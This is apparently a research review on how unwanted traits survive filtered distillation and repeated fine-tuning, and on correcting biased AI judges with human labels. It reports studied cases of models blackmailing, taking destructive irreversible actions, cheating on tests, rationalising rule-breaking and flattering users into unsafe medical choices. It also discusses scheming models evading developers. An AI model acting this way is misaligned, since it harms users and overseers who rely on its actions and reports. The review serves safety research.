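In the blackmail experiment, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails almost every time in the contrived scenario. The student, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, blackmailed in about 5% of runs before training and about 26% after training on Gemma's answers. The rate was between 21% and 31% in each of three training runs. About 4% of the prompts seemed to involve role-play. Deleting them left the rate at 26%, but replacing Gemma's answers to them with a Qwen model's answers lowered it to 8.7%. The Qwen model blackmailed in 2% of runs, so a little of Gemma's influence probably remained.

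The unwanted trait was least visible in the data from the censorship test. The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, which often denies documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the treatment of the Uyghurs. The student was Llama 3.2 3B with pretraining only, which denied about 1% of such facts. A classifier found only four China-sensitive items among the teacher's 20,000 answers. After training on the data with those four removed, the student denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 44% for its teacher. Follow-up experiments suggest that Qwen's answers on politics in general may be responsible. If so, the filter missed them because it removed only China-sensitive items.

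The replication also tested how much stricter filtering helps. Gemma 3 27B, which readily expresses despair when users keep telling it it is wrong, taught a pretrained Qwen model. The first filter deleted 1,011 answers with any sign of negative emotion, and the student's average distress score was 0.68 out of 10. A filter that combined several graders' verdicts deleted almost twice as many, and the score was 0.63, a difference within the variation between training runs. Most of the extra deletions were borderline cases, and 93% never scored above 2 out of 10. The student's distress was much milder than its teacher's, but still greater than that of a student taught by Llama.

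That experiment also directly tested one persona explanation, which was that the Qwen student might have learned that it was Gemma and read in pretraining that Gemma is prone to despair. Deleting every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma, but it was just as distressed as before.

### Agents trained on safe tasks

Unlike chatbots that only give answers, agents also take actions, some of which people can't undo. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to choose destructive actions, such as deleting a file or closing an account, on 150 tasks where those were the right choice. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for 60 safe tasks, such as recording the results of a test. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched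 any of 25 patterns, including words like "delete", "purge" and "clean". They then trained a student on the remaining plans.

They tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks where it could take a destructive action or a reversible one, such as deleting a suspicious file or archiving it. They compared it with two control students. One had a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other had a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks as the biased teacher, but with a reversible action in place of each destructive one. All the models in the table are versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

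| Model | Destructive choice in a single plan | Destructive first action, with tools that run | Runs that destroyed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the teacher with random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the teacher with reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The random-task student's 16.4% shows that some of the effect in the first column did not come from the destructive teacher. Short plans from any teacher taught the student to commit to one action immediately, and that action was sometimes destructive. In the other two columns, where the agent could look at files and policies before acting, this general effect nearly disappeared, but the destructive teacher's influence remained.

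The rates behind these averages varied widely between training runs. Three students trained in the same way made a destructive choice in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of the single plans. Across the three runs, an AI auditor told to flag any hint of disposal found only one bad plan that the keyword filter had missed. With that plan removed from its data, the first student's rate was 27.8% instead of 8.8%, which shows how much chance affects any single result.

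Dang and colleagues tried to identify what carried the trait but couldn't. On prompts that both corpora shared, the destructive teacher's surviving plans chose slightly less consequential actions than the reversible-action teacher's, so they weren't mild versions of destruction, and a student that copied the visible choices should have become more cautious. The filter itself may have created a signal. It deleted between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so the student saw an unusual selection of tasks. An auditor who reads one plan at a time can't detect such a pattern. But transfer also occurred in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most of the data, so transfer doesn't require heavy selection.

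Subliminal learning could explain much of why unwanted traits survive filtering, since teacher and student were usually the same model. When the student was a Qwen model instead, the average rate of destructive choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the three students ended well below its starting rate.

The researchers repeated the test with a milder habit. A teacher learned to fix every file-permission problem with chmod, a command that changes who may read, edit or run a file, even where other commands would do. Its students trained on system-monitoring tasks that involved no permissions. When the teacher was the 8-billion-parameter Llama, students built on three different models used chmod first in 30–55% of tasks, up from 0–10% before training. When the teacher was a 3-billion-parameter Llama, there was little or no increase. Each figure comes from only 20 tasks.

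### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

A filter that checks whether an answer is acceptable may not filter the reasoning behind it. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a model wrote solutions to coding problems under a prompt that encouraged it to cheat on the tests. The researchers kept only the honest solutions and trained the model on them without that prompt. Azarbal, who led the work, reports that training on perfectly labelled outcomes can still make a model more likely to cheat, even on problems from the same source as the training problems.

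A likely cause is the reasoning in the training data. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. A student that learns to think so much about the tests is closer to exploiting them, even though none of this reasoning is cheating and a careful programmer might well notice a faulty test.

Filters also miss some outright cheating, and a small amount may be enough to cause harm. *Countdown-Code* describes a small test environment where a model can either solve a maths puzzle or tamper with the program that checks its answer. Students learned to cheat when only 1% of the example answers used for distillation involved cheating, and the behaviour resurfaced during later reinforcement learning. Even a filter that catches nine out of ten cheating answers may therefore not be strict enough. If 10%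 of a teacher's answers involve cheating, about 1.1% of the answers left after filtering still will.

In motivated reasoning, a model starts from the conclusion it prefers and finds arguments to justify it. The teacher model in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) had learned to favour gambles over guaranteed outcomes. When a rule required the guaranteed option, the teacher sometimes rationalised its choices. Student models based on Qwen, Gemma and Llama all became motivated reasoners after supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's reasoning and answers.

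One of the training sets contained only dilemmas in which the rules allowed either option, so none of its answers could break a rule and a filter for violations would remove nothing. Students of the motivated teacher could still learn from it to rationalise breaking rules. This isn't subliminal transfer in the strict sense, because the teacher's preference for gambles was visible in which options it chose and how it argued for them. It is closer to transfer through a mild trace of that preference, which someone would recognise as a fault only if they already knew what it led to. The post is an informal report from the end of November 2026, and other researchers have had little time to check it.

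### What fills the gap that a filter leaves

Mild traces, an inferred persona and underspecified behaviour are compatible explanations. When a developer deletes every answer on some subject, the training data doesn't fully specify how the student should respond when that subject comes up. Either faint traces of the trait or a general impression of the teacher's character can then shape its response.

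Google DeepMind defines underspecification more narrowly, as a return to habits from pretraining. That doesn't describe the Llama student in the censorship test, which denied almost none of the facts after pretraining alone. After training with the China-related answers deleted, it moved most of the way towards Qwen's behaviour. When the researcher added 660 prompts about China, the student denied 48% of the facts if Qwen had answered the prompts, and about 5% if an honest teacher had. The student relied on the teacher's other answers only when it had no explicit examples to follow.

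Dang and colleagues found something similar in agents. When the instructions forbade destruction, the students destroyed something in 0–3% of trials in nearly every setting. The teacher's influence appeared mostly when the instructions left the choice open. Explicit rules therefore seem to offer some protection, but developers can't write one for every situation an agent will meet.

Of the two possible explanations, mild traces of the trait have more direct support. Azarbal's honest solutions contain an unusual amount of thinking about tests, and Koghuashvili's harmless dilemmas contain visible gambles. But this explanation is hard to refute, because whenever a filter fails, someone can suggest that it missed fainter traces. If the traces caught by the stricter filter for Gemma's distress were responsible, removing them should have helped noticeably, but it barely did. The cause could still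 be weaker signs of distress, or something that isn't recognisable as distress.

The persona explanation accounts more naturally for the link between role-play and blackmail, since the two behaviours share no subject matter. But the evidence suggests that the student doesn't adopt or reject a single character as a whole. Gemini's three traits responded differently to the same change of teacher, date confusion grew gradually, and the Qwen student still showed distress after it had stopped calling itself Gemma. A weaker version of the explanation fits better, in which the student picks up several loosely connected tendencies and learning one leads it to learn some others. This version is hard to distinguish from ordinary generalisation.

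Deleting the flattering teacher's visibly flattering answers doesn't make the remaining ones evidence of R alone, because they came from the same policy, which was trained on R + δ. The reward error may still show in which business plans the teacher discusses at length or how it opens a reply, and a student can extrapolate from such details to the cases that the filter removed.

### Traits that didn't transfer

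Several attempts to pass on a trait failed. In the open replication, a pretrained Qwen model learned from the same blackmailing Gemma teacher as Nemotron, yet it blackmailed in at most 1% of runs. It seems to have understood the scenario, since in one run it dismissed the emails about the affair as personal and sent a colleague a warning about strategy instead. Llama 3.2 3B hardly ever blackmailed either, but nearly half of its outputs in that test degenerated into gibberish or similar errors. It may have been unable to carry out the blackmail, so its low rate is weak evidence that it didn't inherit the trait.

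Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to act destructively only when a trigger phrase appeared, and its students inherited none of this behaviour. The teacher had learned the habit less thoroughly than the other teachers had learned theirs, which may be the reason. Conditional traits can transfer, however, as with the student that answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name.

The failed transfer closest to commercial practice also concerns censorship. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. To measure censorship, they paired each question about China with a similar one about another country, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI judges scored every answer for censorship from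 0 to 100. On 76 pairs about politics, the teacher's answers about China scored 45 points higher than its answers about other countries. The student's gap was 0.4 points before training and −1.4 points after, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Yu and colleagues work for CTGT, which develops and promotes these finance models, and AI judges did nearly all of the scoring. Still, the researchers published their questions and code, and the teacher's gap is large enough to show that the test can detect censorship.

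The GPT-OSS experiment was run under different conditions from the Qwen and Llama one, which may explain why their results look like opposites. The Llama student had only been pretrained, and it learned from 20,000 answers on all kinds of subjects. GPT-OSS was a much larger model that already had settled ways of answering political questions, and it saw only the teacher's financial reasoning. It therefore had less left to learn about answering political questions, and less evidence of how the teacher would answer them. Earlier post-training isn't a reliable defence, however, since Nemotron had already had chat training and still picked up blackmail.

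### Could distillation leave bad motives behind?

If some traits don't pass from teacher to student, developers might use distillation to get rid of them. Ryan Greenblatt makes this case in *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, a 2025 essay for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. He considers a developer with a powerful model that may have learned to work against its developers, perhaps because its reinforcement learning rewarded a lot of cheating. The developer chooses tasks on which the model shows its skills without cheating, deletes any suspicious answers, and trains a weaker model that nobody suspects on the remaining answers. The student might then gain the teacher's skills without its motives.

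Filtering out cheating during the original training may be impossible. The model learns useful things even from answers that partly cheat, so a developer who discards them also loses skills. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever gets past the filter, so the model learns to cheat in ways the filter misses. Neither problem arises in distillation, because the strong model already exists and can produce as many answers as needed on any chosen tasks. Copying the strong model's skills into the original base model also takes far less compute than the reinforcement learning that produced them, so a developer can try many times.

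The essay also offers a more speculative hope that a student trained only to imitate might end up predicting a range of possible agents that all behave alike on the training tasks, instead of acting as one agent with a consistent plan. Some of those agents would be bad at scheming, and their mistakes would be easier to catch.

Redwood Research is cautious about whether any of this would work, and rates distillation as mildly to moderately promising. The filter might miss subtle sabotage. In that case, developers could question the student about suspicious answers during training, since there may be a period when it understands the sabotage but isn't yet inclined to hide it. It would be worse if none of the answers were bad, but together they contained enough information about the teacher for the student to develop a similar internal structure and the same motives. The scheming may also have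 a cause unrelated to particular answers, for example if training any sufficiently capable model tends to produce a schemer.

The 2026 experiments make the worry about harmless-looking data more serious than when the essay appeared. Student models acquired blackmail, censorship and a preference for deletion from filtered data. These are habits, however, and nobody has shown that a hidden long-term plan would transfer in the same way.

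The choice of student also involves a trade-off. Distilling the strong model back into its own base model takes the fewest resources, but teacher and student then share starting weights, which is when subliminal learning is strongest. A student from another family avoids much of that risk but may lose some skills. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* examines why models often get worse when they train on a different model's outputs. One of its hypotheses is that the student has to reason in an unfamiliar style. For example, Qwen models trained on a Llama model's answers stopped laying out their mathematics in their usual way.

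The finance experiment is the best evidence that the plan can succeed, since the student became better at financial reasoning without becoming more censored. But another student in the same experiment trained on its own corrected work, without using DeepSeek, and scored just as well. For that task, the developers could have gained the skills without taking any risk from the teacher.

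## Do inherited traits grow, persist or fade when training is repeated?

A student model that has picked up an unwanted trait may teach the next model, and the trait can then grow, stay the same or fade. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* tests this with seven traits and more than a thousand trained models. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. This was mostly true when models copied their predecessors, but training on preferences had a different result.

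### Seven traits in a chain of models

The University of Chicago researchers chose a mix of harmful and odd traits: sycophancy, misalignment (reckless financial advice), hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism, a mystical and gushing tone that they call bliss, and pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA. They scored the NVIDIA trait as general caution because they thought a view about one company was too narrow to last many cycles.

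To pass a trait on by copying, they did the following:

1. They fine-tuned the original model on a small set of examples that show the trait. This produced the seed model.
2. The seed model answered open-ended questions about everyday dilemmas.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those answers.
4. The new model answered questions in its turn, and the cycle repeated.

Every cycle started from the original weights, so a trait could reach the next model only through the data. In a second version, the models learned from documents instead of answers. Each model wrote these documents freely from neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition". This setup roughly imitates pretraining on web text.

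GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 test questions per trait, rating both the trait and coherence from 1 to 100. The researchers count a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later is at least 15 points above the seed model's.

The third version used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO reads the formula for the ideal RLHF policy backwards and treats β · log(π/π_ref) as the reward that the model π implicitly gives an answer, where π_ref is the model at the start of training. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

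−log σ(β · log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β · log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))).

After the seed cycle, the preferred answer in these runs always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model. Nobody judged the answers; they were paired as if users always liked the newer style better.

| Training method | Each cycle starts from | What happened to the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Copying answers | The original model | Mostly persisted or faded |
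| Copying documents | The original model | Grew in 12 of 270 trials |
| Copying documents | The previous model | Did not grow |
| DPO | The previous model | Grew strongly for bliss and superstitious optimism, moderately for misanthropy, very little for misalignment |
| DPO | The original model | Mostly did not grow |

Whether a trait grew with repeated copying depended on tiny differences in the data. Superstitious optimism grew when the seed model had learned from 24 examples and each later cycle used 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. More data made traits steadier but not stronger. Bliss stayed at the same level when each cycle used 250 or 1,000 answers, and in some runs it lasted at least 20 cycles.

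The researchers find this encouraging, because each new generation then shows at most about as much of a trait as the one before. But a reward error that persists for 20 generations without growing can still do harm in each of them.

### Incoherent models and failed replications

When copying did make a trait grow, the model usually became incoherent. One superstitiously optimistic model reached nearly the maximum score by writing little except lucky emojis. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had become hopeless kept repeating "I'm sorry". The paper describes this loss of coherence as a natural deterrent, and a developer would notice a model that writes mostly emojis.

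Sycophancy was an exception. Models that became more sycophantic fell into formulaic praise but stayed fluent, and they endorsed plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Continual DPO also left most models fairly coherent by the judge's score, although their sentences became much shorter. The traits a developer would most want to catch may therefore do the least visible damage.

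The researchers also tried to reproduce the cases where a trait grew under answer copying, using new random seeds. When they kept the same seed model and repeated only the later cycles, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. Hopelessness was the trait in 36 of those 43. When they retrained the seed model as well, the trait grew in 1 of 170 runs.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples raised the seed model's score from about 5 to about 40, and two more examples raised it past 80. With such a narrow transition, a retrained seed model often never acquired the trait, so there was nothing to amplify. The 43 runs are the fairer test, and they suggest that luck explains some but not all of the growth under copying.

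### Why the starting point matters

Continuing from the previous weights wasn't enough to make a trait grow, since document training also did this and the trait didn't grow. Training a model on a representative sample of its own output doesn't change it on average, so any change is due to chance.

DPO adds a direction. The reward that best explains the pairs in this experiment is the logarithm of how much likelier the latest model is to give an answer than the original model, so each cycle rewards whatever has changed since the start. Suppose the original model flatters half the time and the latest one 55% of the time, a difference of 0.2 in log-odds. Call the difference x, and suppose one cycle of training adds k · x to the log-odds of the model it starts from. Then the difference becomes

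(1 + k) · x if training continues from the latest model, and
k · x if it restarts from the original.

With k = 0.5, five more cycles raise flattery to 82% under continual training, while restarting brings it back to almost exactly 50%. Restarting protects the developer only while k is below 1. If DPO ran until it fitted the pairs perfectly, k would equal 1/β, which is at least 2.5 for the values of β in the study. The trait would then grow even with restarts. Short training runs stop well before that point. The only restarted set-up in which the trait grew used a large dataset and a learning rate that never declined, and its scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

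Traits also grew from differences that were at first too small for the judge to detect. In the continual DPO runs for superstitious optimism and bliss, the early models scored about the same as the original model, and the scores then climbed for several cycles.

### Chains in which a leaning grew

Traits have also grown in other experiments that used no preference labels. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on its own news writing and found that it leaned further to the political right over the generations. The bias persisted even when they reduced model collapse.

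An earlier version of the paper, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), describes the procedure. The researchers first trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then generated a new version of the collection by reading 64 tokens at a time and predicting the next 64. The researchers trained the model further on this new version and repeated the process for ten generations, each starting from the previous one's weights. They measured the political leaning of the generated text with a classifier they had trained on human-written articles. The text became repetitive in later generations, and so increasingly unlike the articles used to train the classifier.

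The finding seems to contradict the steady traits in Chicago. One difference is that, for the main political measurements, GPT-2 chose its continuations deterministically instead of sampling from its probabilities. A model that slightly prefers one phrasing will then use it every time, and its successor learns an absolute preference. This may explain part of the growth.

A simulation in the same paper supports the same conclusion. The true distribution had an average of 0.5, and a biased starting model had an average of 0.6. When each round gave extra weight to data that the previous model considered likely, the estimates drifted to 0.6 and became increasingly concentrated. Without the weighting, they stayed at 0.5 for ten rounds.

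In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues ran chains of models without changing any weights. Each model read examples that its predecessor had written, worked out a rule and wrote new examples. The task was to say which of five objects switch on a light. To plant a bias, the researchers named one object "screen" and told the models to turn off the screen after the experiment, an instruction unrelated to the rule. Strong evidence about the true rule held the bias back. When the examples gave only weak evidence, the models became nearly certain that the screen doesn't switch on the light under five of six versions of the prompt.

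The same pattern appeared when models invented acronyms, a task in which they prefer common words. A chain that started with 4 common words among 20 examples ended with about 94% common words, while one that started with 2 ended with 44%, so the starting data still had some influence.

Their last experiment did change the weights. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model wrote answers, another model ranked them by helpfulness, and DPO trained the first model on the ranking. Each update counted as a generation. The answers grew much longer than those from ordinary RLHF. The judge stayed the same while the policy changed, so the experiment fits the theory of repeated training against a fixed judge.

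A trait can grow and then fade within a single chain. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models for ten generations, using 50,000 generated passages per generation and restarting from the base model each time. They measured how systematically the form of a sentence follows its meaning. Without filtering, this score rose to 0.47 in the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It also rose and then fell when the first data was already highly regular. The score measures grammar, not values, but the result shows that short chains can mislead, since an experiment that stopped after three generations would have shown only the rise.

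Text can also drift when models pass it along without any training. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had models rephrase, continue or take inspiration from a text and hand the result to the next model, for 50 steps. The texts moved towards levels of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length that depended less and less on the original. They converged more strongly when the instructions were looser, and toxicity converged more strongly than length.

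### When a model judges its own work

The judge in Ren's last experiment was a separate model. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied models that judge their own writing. In self-refinement, a model critiques and revises its own answer, as in constitutional AI, but keeps the revision only if it scores it higher than the previous version. The model's weights don't change. The researchers repeated this ten times on translation, on writing with required words and on maths.

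For translation, perfect work scores 0 and each error costs points, down to −25. Self-bias is the model's score for its own translation minus a human's score. One graduate student rated a sample of translations from Yoruba, with these results:

| Model | Self-bias in the first draft | Self-bias after ten revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

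The human scores didn't measurably improve, so the models were giving higher scores to work of the same quality. In one example, GPT-4 and the human both gave the first draft −11. Two revisions later, the translation described "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". GPT-4 rated it perfect, and the human still gave it −11.

The rule for accepting revisions can produce this effect by itself, because the model keeps changes that it overrates along with real improvements. This is the same over-optimisation, occurring within a single answer.

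Self-rewarding language models, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, make the loop part of training. The model scores its own answers and trains on the scores, so the policy and the judge change together. Ren and colleagues note that such methods don't directly fit their theory, in which models pass on examples rather than evaluations.

A changing judge could make an error grow much faster. Against the fixed judge that prefers flattery by 0.2, a student that starts at 50% flatters 73% of the time after five rounds of continual training. If the student instead becomes its own judge after the first round, and its preference for flattery exactly equals its own log-odds of flattering, those log-odds double in each later round and flattery reaches 96% after round five. This is close to a worst case. Models often judge better than they write, which constitutional AI relies on, and a self-judging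 model that ranked the plain answer first would train itself to flatter less.

### Why the results differ

The experimental results conflict less once we separate copying from selection. In nearly all the cases where a trait grows, some step selects for what the model already tends towards.

| Experiment | Length of chain | Weights carried forward | What favours the existing leaning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
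| *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, copying answers | Up to 20 cycles or more | Mostly no | Nothing | Persisted or faded |
| *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, continual DPO | Several cycles | Yes | Newer answers always beat the original model's | Grew |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 generations | Yes | Deterministic writing | Grew |
| Ren and colleagues, prompts only | 6 generations or more | No training | Models settle on the likeliest rule | Grew |
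| Ren and colleagues, DPO | One generation per update | Yes | A fixed AI judge | Grew |
| Guo and colleagues | 10 generations | No | No deliberate selection | Rose, then fell |
| Xu and colleagues | 10 revisions | No training | The model's own scores | Grew |
| Perez and colleagues | 50 steps | No training | The model's habits when it rewrites | Drifted to a common level |

Carrying weights forward from one cycle to the next lets the effects of selection add up, but it isn't necessary, because a prompt or dataset can also carry a leaning. A trait can rise or fall by chance when each cycle uses a few dozen examples, but it mostly holds steady with hundreds. These conclusions are an interpretation of studies that used different models and measured different things, and no single experiment varied all of these conditions together.

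### Which stage of training sets a model's values?

If preference training makes traits grow, it matters how much it changes a model's values in a normal training run. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four pretrained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through a single run of SFT and then preference training. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

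SFT set the models' stances early. On immigration, the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points when it trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. The share came close to its peak after only 9% of the training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, it became more supportive instead. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive, so the model took on the most common stance in each dataset. Developers usually choose such datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, without considering how they might affect its political stances.

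Preference training on two popular datasets had much less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which slightly understates it, since support on climate change rose by 20 points under standard RLHF and by 27 under a newer method. The effect was small mainly because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style and seldom in stance.

The researchers tested this by having a large Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supporting answers as preferred, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points. When they preferred the opposing answers, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because SFT had left it leaning towards support. Standard RLHF barely changed the model's stance in either direction because it penalises drifting from the starting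 model.

DPO thus strengthened an existing leaning more easily than it reversed one, even in a single round. Together with the Chicago results, this suggests that copying gives a model a trait and repeated preference training strengthens it, provided the preferred answers show more of the trait than the rejected ones.

### From planted traits to real reward errors

A large developer's training differs from these experiments in ways that could strengthen or weaken inherited traits. The Chicago team used between 40 and 160 preference pairs in most DPO cycles, adjusted the models with LoRA, and tested only single questions. No model in the chains that changed weights had more than 70 billion parameters. The paper leaves open whether its findings hold at the scale and variety of frontier training, where each model learns from many datasets and teachers at once. Other data, or human labels that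 conflict with a trait, could dilute it.

The preferences in the experiment were also unusually one-sided, since every pair favoured the newer model. Real labels consistently favour some traits but show no consistent preference on most. Ordinary preference data probably does little to shift a model's opinion on immigration, as Bhatia and colleagues found, whereas many datasets reward length and flattery. The Chicago team name sycophancy, exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging as traits to watch. People's tastes may also change. Qiu and colleagues suggested in 2025 that users gradually adopt the beliefs of the models they talk to, and a judge who has come to like what the model does will reward more of it.

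Whether a developer restarts or continues depends partly on the timescale. A company restarts when it pretrains a new base model and fine-tunes it on its predecessor's answers, so that only the data carries the old errors forward. It continues when it keeps updating a deployed model on fresh user feedback. The same company may do both, in which case errors would pass slowly from one major model to the next and might grow from one update to the next.

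Real reward errors are also subtler than a model that calls itself a flame or answers in emojis, so the 15-point threshold may be too coarse for them. An error that rose by two points per cycle would gain only 12 points in six cycles, and the study would count it as persisting rather than growing. Over 20 cycles it would gain 40 points, but the 20-cycle copying runs showed no such rise. A slowly growing error could still go unnoticed in a short chain of continual preference training, where growth is most likely.

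## What keeps errors from building up?

Developers can limit an inherited error by restarting each generation from the original model, keeping original data in the training mix, or replacing a teacher's suspect answers. None of these methods shows how far the teacher is from the true objective. That information has to come from something other than the teacher's own behaviour, such as human labels, written principles, tests for particular faults or what the student learned in pretraining.

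### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

Suppose an AI judge compares 10,000 pairs of answers, each with a plain answer A and a flattering answer B, and prefers B in 62% of them. The developer picks 300 of the pairs at random and has people judge them too. On those 300, the AI prefers B 61% of the time and people prefer it 48% of the time. The AI therefore overstates people's preference for B by about 13 points, and the corrected estimate for all the pairs is

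62% − (61% − 48%) = 49%.

Simply adding the human labels to the AI labels would have had almost no effect, because the AI labels outnumber them 33 to 1. The 10,300 labels together favour B 61.6% of the time.

The corrected figure's uncertainty depends mostly on how often the AI and the people disagree on individual pairs. If they disagree on 45 of the 300, the 95% margin of error is about 4.2 percentage points. The developer then knows that 62% is wrong, but not which answer most people prefer. If they disagree on 75, the margin is 5.5 points. The 300 human labels alone would give a margin of 5.7 points, so the 10,000 AI labels add very little.

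A developer can get a more precise estimate by giving the AI labels only partial weight. The corrected estimate is the human figure of 48% plus the 1-point difference between the AI's results on all the pairs and on the sample. With 75 disagreements, adding only half of that difference gives 48.5% and narrows the margin of error to 4.8 points. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) chooses such a weight separately for each pair of models it compares. In its simulations, the weight approached one for a perfect judge and zero for an uninformative one.

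Survey statisticians have used corrections like this since at least the 1970s, and Angelopoulos and colleagues developed the modern version, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. Its advantage over a panel of AI judges is that it doesn't need the judges to make different mistakes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a case in which every judge failed on the same examples, about 8% of the total. The estimates remained valid because people checked a random selection of the examples. Bad judges only increase the number of human labels needed for a given precision.

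### Carrying the correction into training

A developer usually wants a better student, not a better percentage. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* applies the same subtraction to the training loss, the number that training tries to make small:

corrected loss = loss on all pairs with AI labels − (loss on the double-labelled pairs with AI labels − loss on the same pairs with human labels).

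If the AI judge rewards flattery, the term in brackets estimates how much this distorts the loss, and the subtraction removes the distortion on average. The method also reweights the human-labelled pairs when their answers come from a different model than the AI-labelled ones, since the judge may make different errors on different models' answers.

The paper proves that the student then approaches the best available policy even if the AI judge stays biased. Under its stronger assumptions, the remaining shortfall is roughly proportional to

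√(v/N) + √(vν/n),

plus a term for mistakes in the reweighting. N is the number of AI labels, n the number of human labels, ν the share of pairs on which the two disagree, and v a measure of how flexible the model is. The second term depends on ν/n, so a judge that disagrees with people a quarter as often needs a quarter as many human labels. The proof takes human labels as correct and requires the human-labelled answers to cover the kinds of answers the student might give.

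In the experiments, the AI judge had a different planted bias for each of three tasks. Other models stood in for people and supplied the correct labels, by default for 20% of the pairs. The table shows how often these stand-in models preferred the student's answers to a reference answer (or, for film reviews, to the starting model's).

| Task | Planted bias | Labels simply mixed | Labels corrected | Correct labels throughout |
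|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Favours the first answer | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Favours longer answers | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Favours answers the judge itself finds probable | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap between mixed and fully correct labels. In the summary task, it still helped when only 5% of the pairs had correct labels. These tests were fairly demanding, because the judges agreed with the correct labels on only 63–67% of pairs. But a model's labels are presumably more consistent than people's, so human labels might bring a smaller improvement.

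Even a partial correction can stop an error from growing. Suppose the error follows the recursion δ(next) = a · δ + b, and a developer corrects each generation's labels but leaves a share c of the error in place. The next error is then c · (a · δ + b). To use invented numbers, if a = 1.2, an uncorrected error grows without limit, but it levels off if the developer removes more than a sixth of it in each generation. If b = 0.1 and the correction removes half, the error settles at 0.125. This calculation assumes that the developer collects fresh human labels for every generation, because each new student gives different answers and each new judge makes different mistakes.

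### Which pairs should people and judges label?

Choosing comparisons at random wastes effort on easy ones, so developers often look for those that would improve a reward model most. Selecting comparisons this way can bring back a bias that an earlier correction had balanced out. Suppose that, after the correction, a judge overrates flattery in business questions and underrates it equally in personal ones. The errors cancel if the two kinds of question are equally common. If the developer selects mostly business questions because the reward model's predictions are uncertain on them, the reward model learns to favour flattery.

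*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates the human reward and the judge's bias together. The method avoids comparisons where a change in either one would affect the judge's verdict in the same way, since these are of little use. It also gives priority to errors that would change the student's behaviour. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, it reduced the estimated harm to the student's policy by an average of 29.1% across 17 judges and 15 labelling budgets, compared with a similar method that ignored the bias when choosing pairs. Du and colleagues also show that this advantage can reverse if the developer's description of the judge's bias is poor, and that description has to come from older human labels.

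Developers can also use human labels to fit a small probe to the judge's internal activity, as *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) does. A probe with 41 adjustable numbers predicted people's preferences better than the judge did after retraining had adjusted all 23.6 billion of its weights, using the same 3,349 human labels. Students trained on the probe's labels did better than students trained on the judge's verdicts in four of five tests, and equally well in the fifth. This suggests that some judges carry information about human preferences that their verdicts don't reflect. Young's latent value hypothesis makes a similar claim about models that judge better than they write. But a probe fitted to one kind of question doesn't work reliably on another, so developers need new labels for new subjects.

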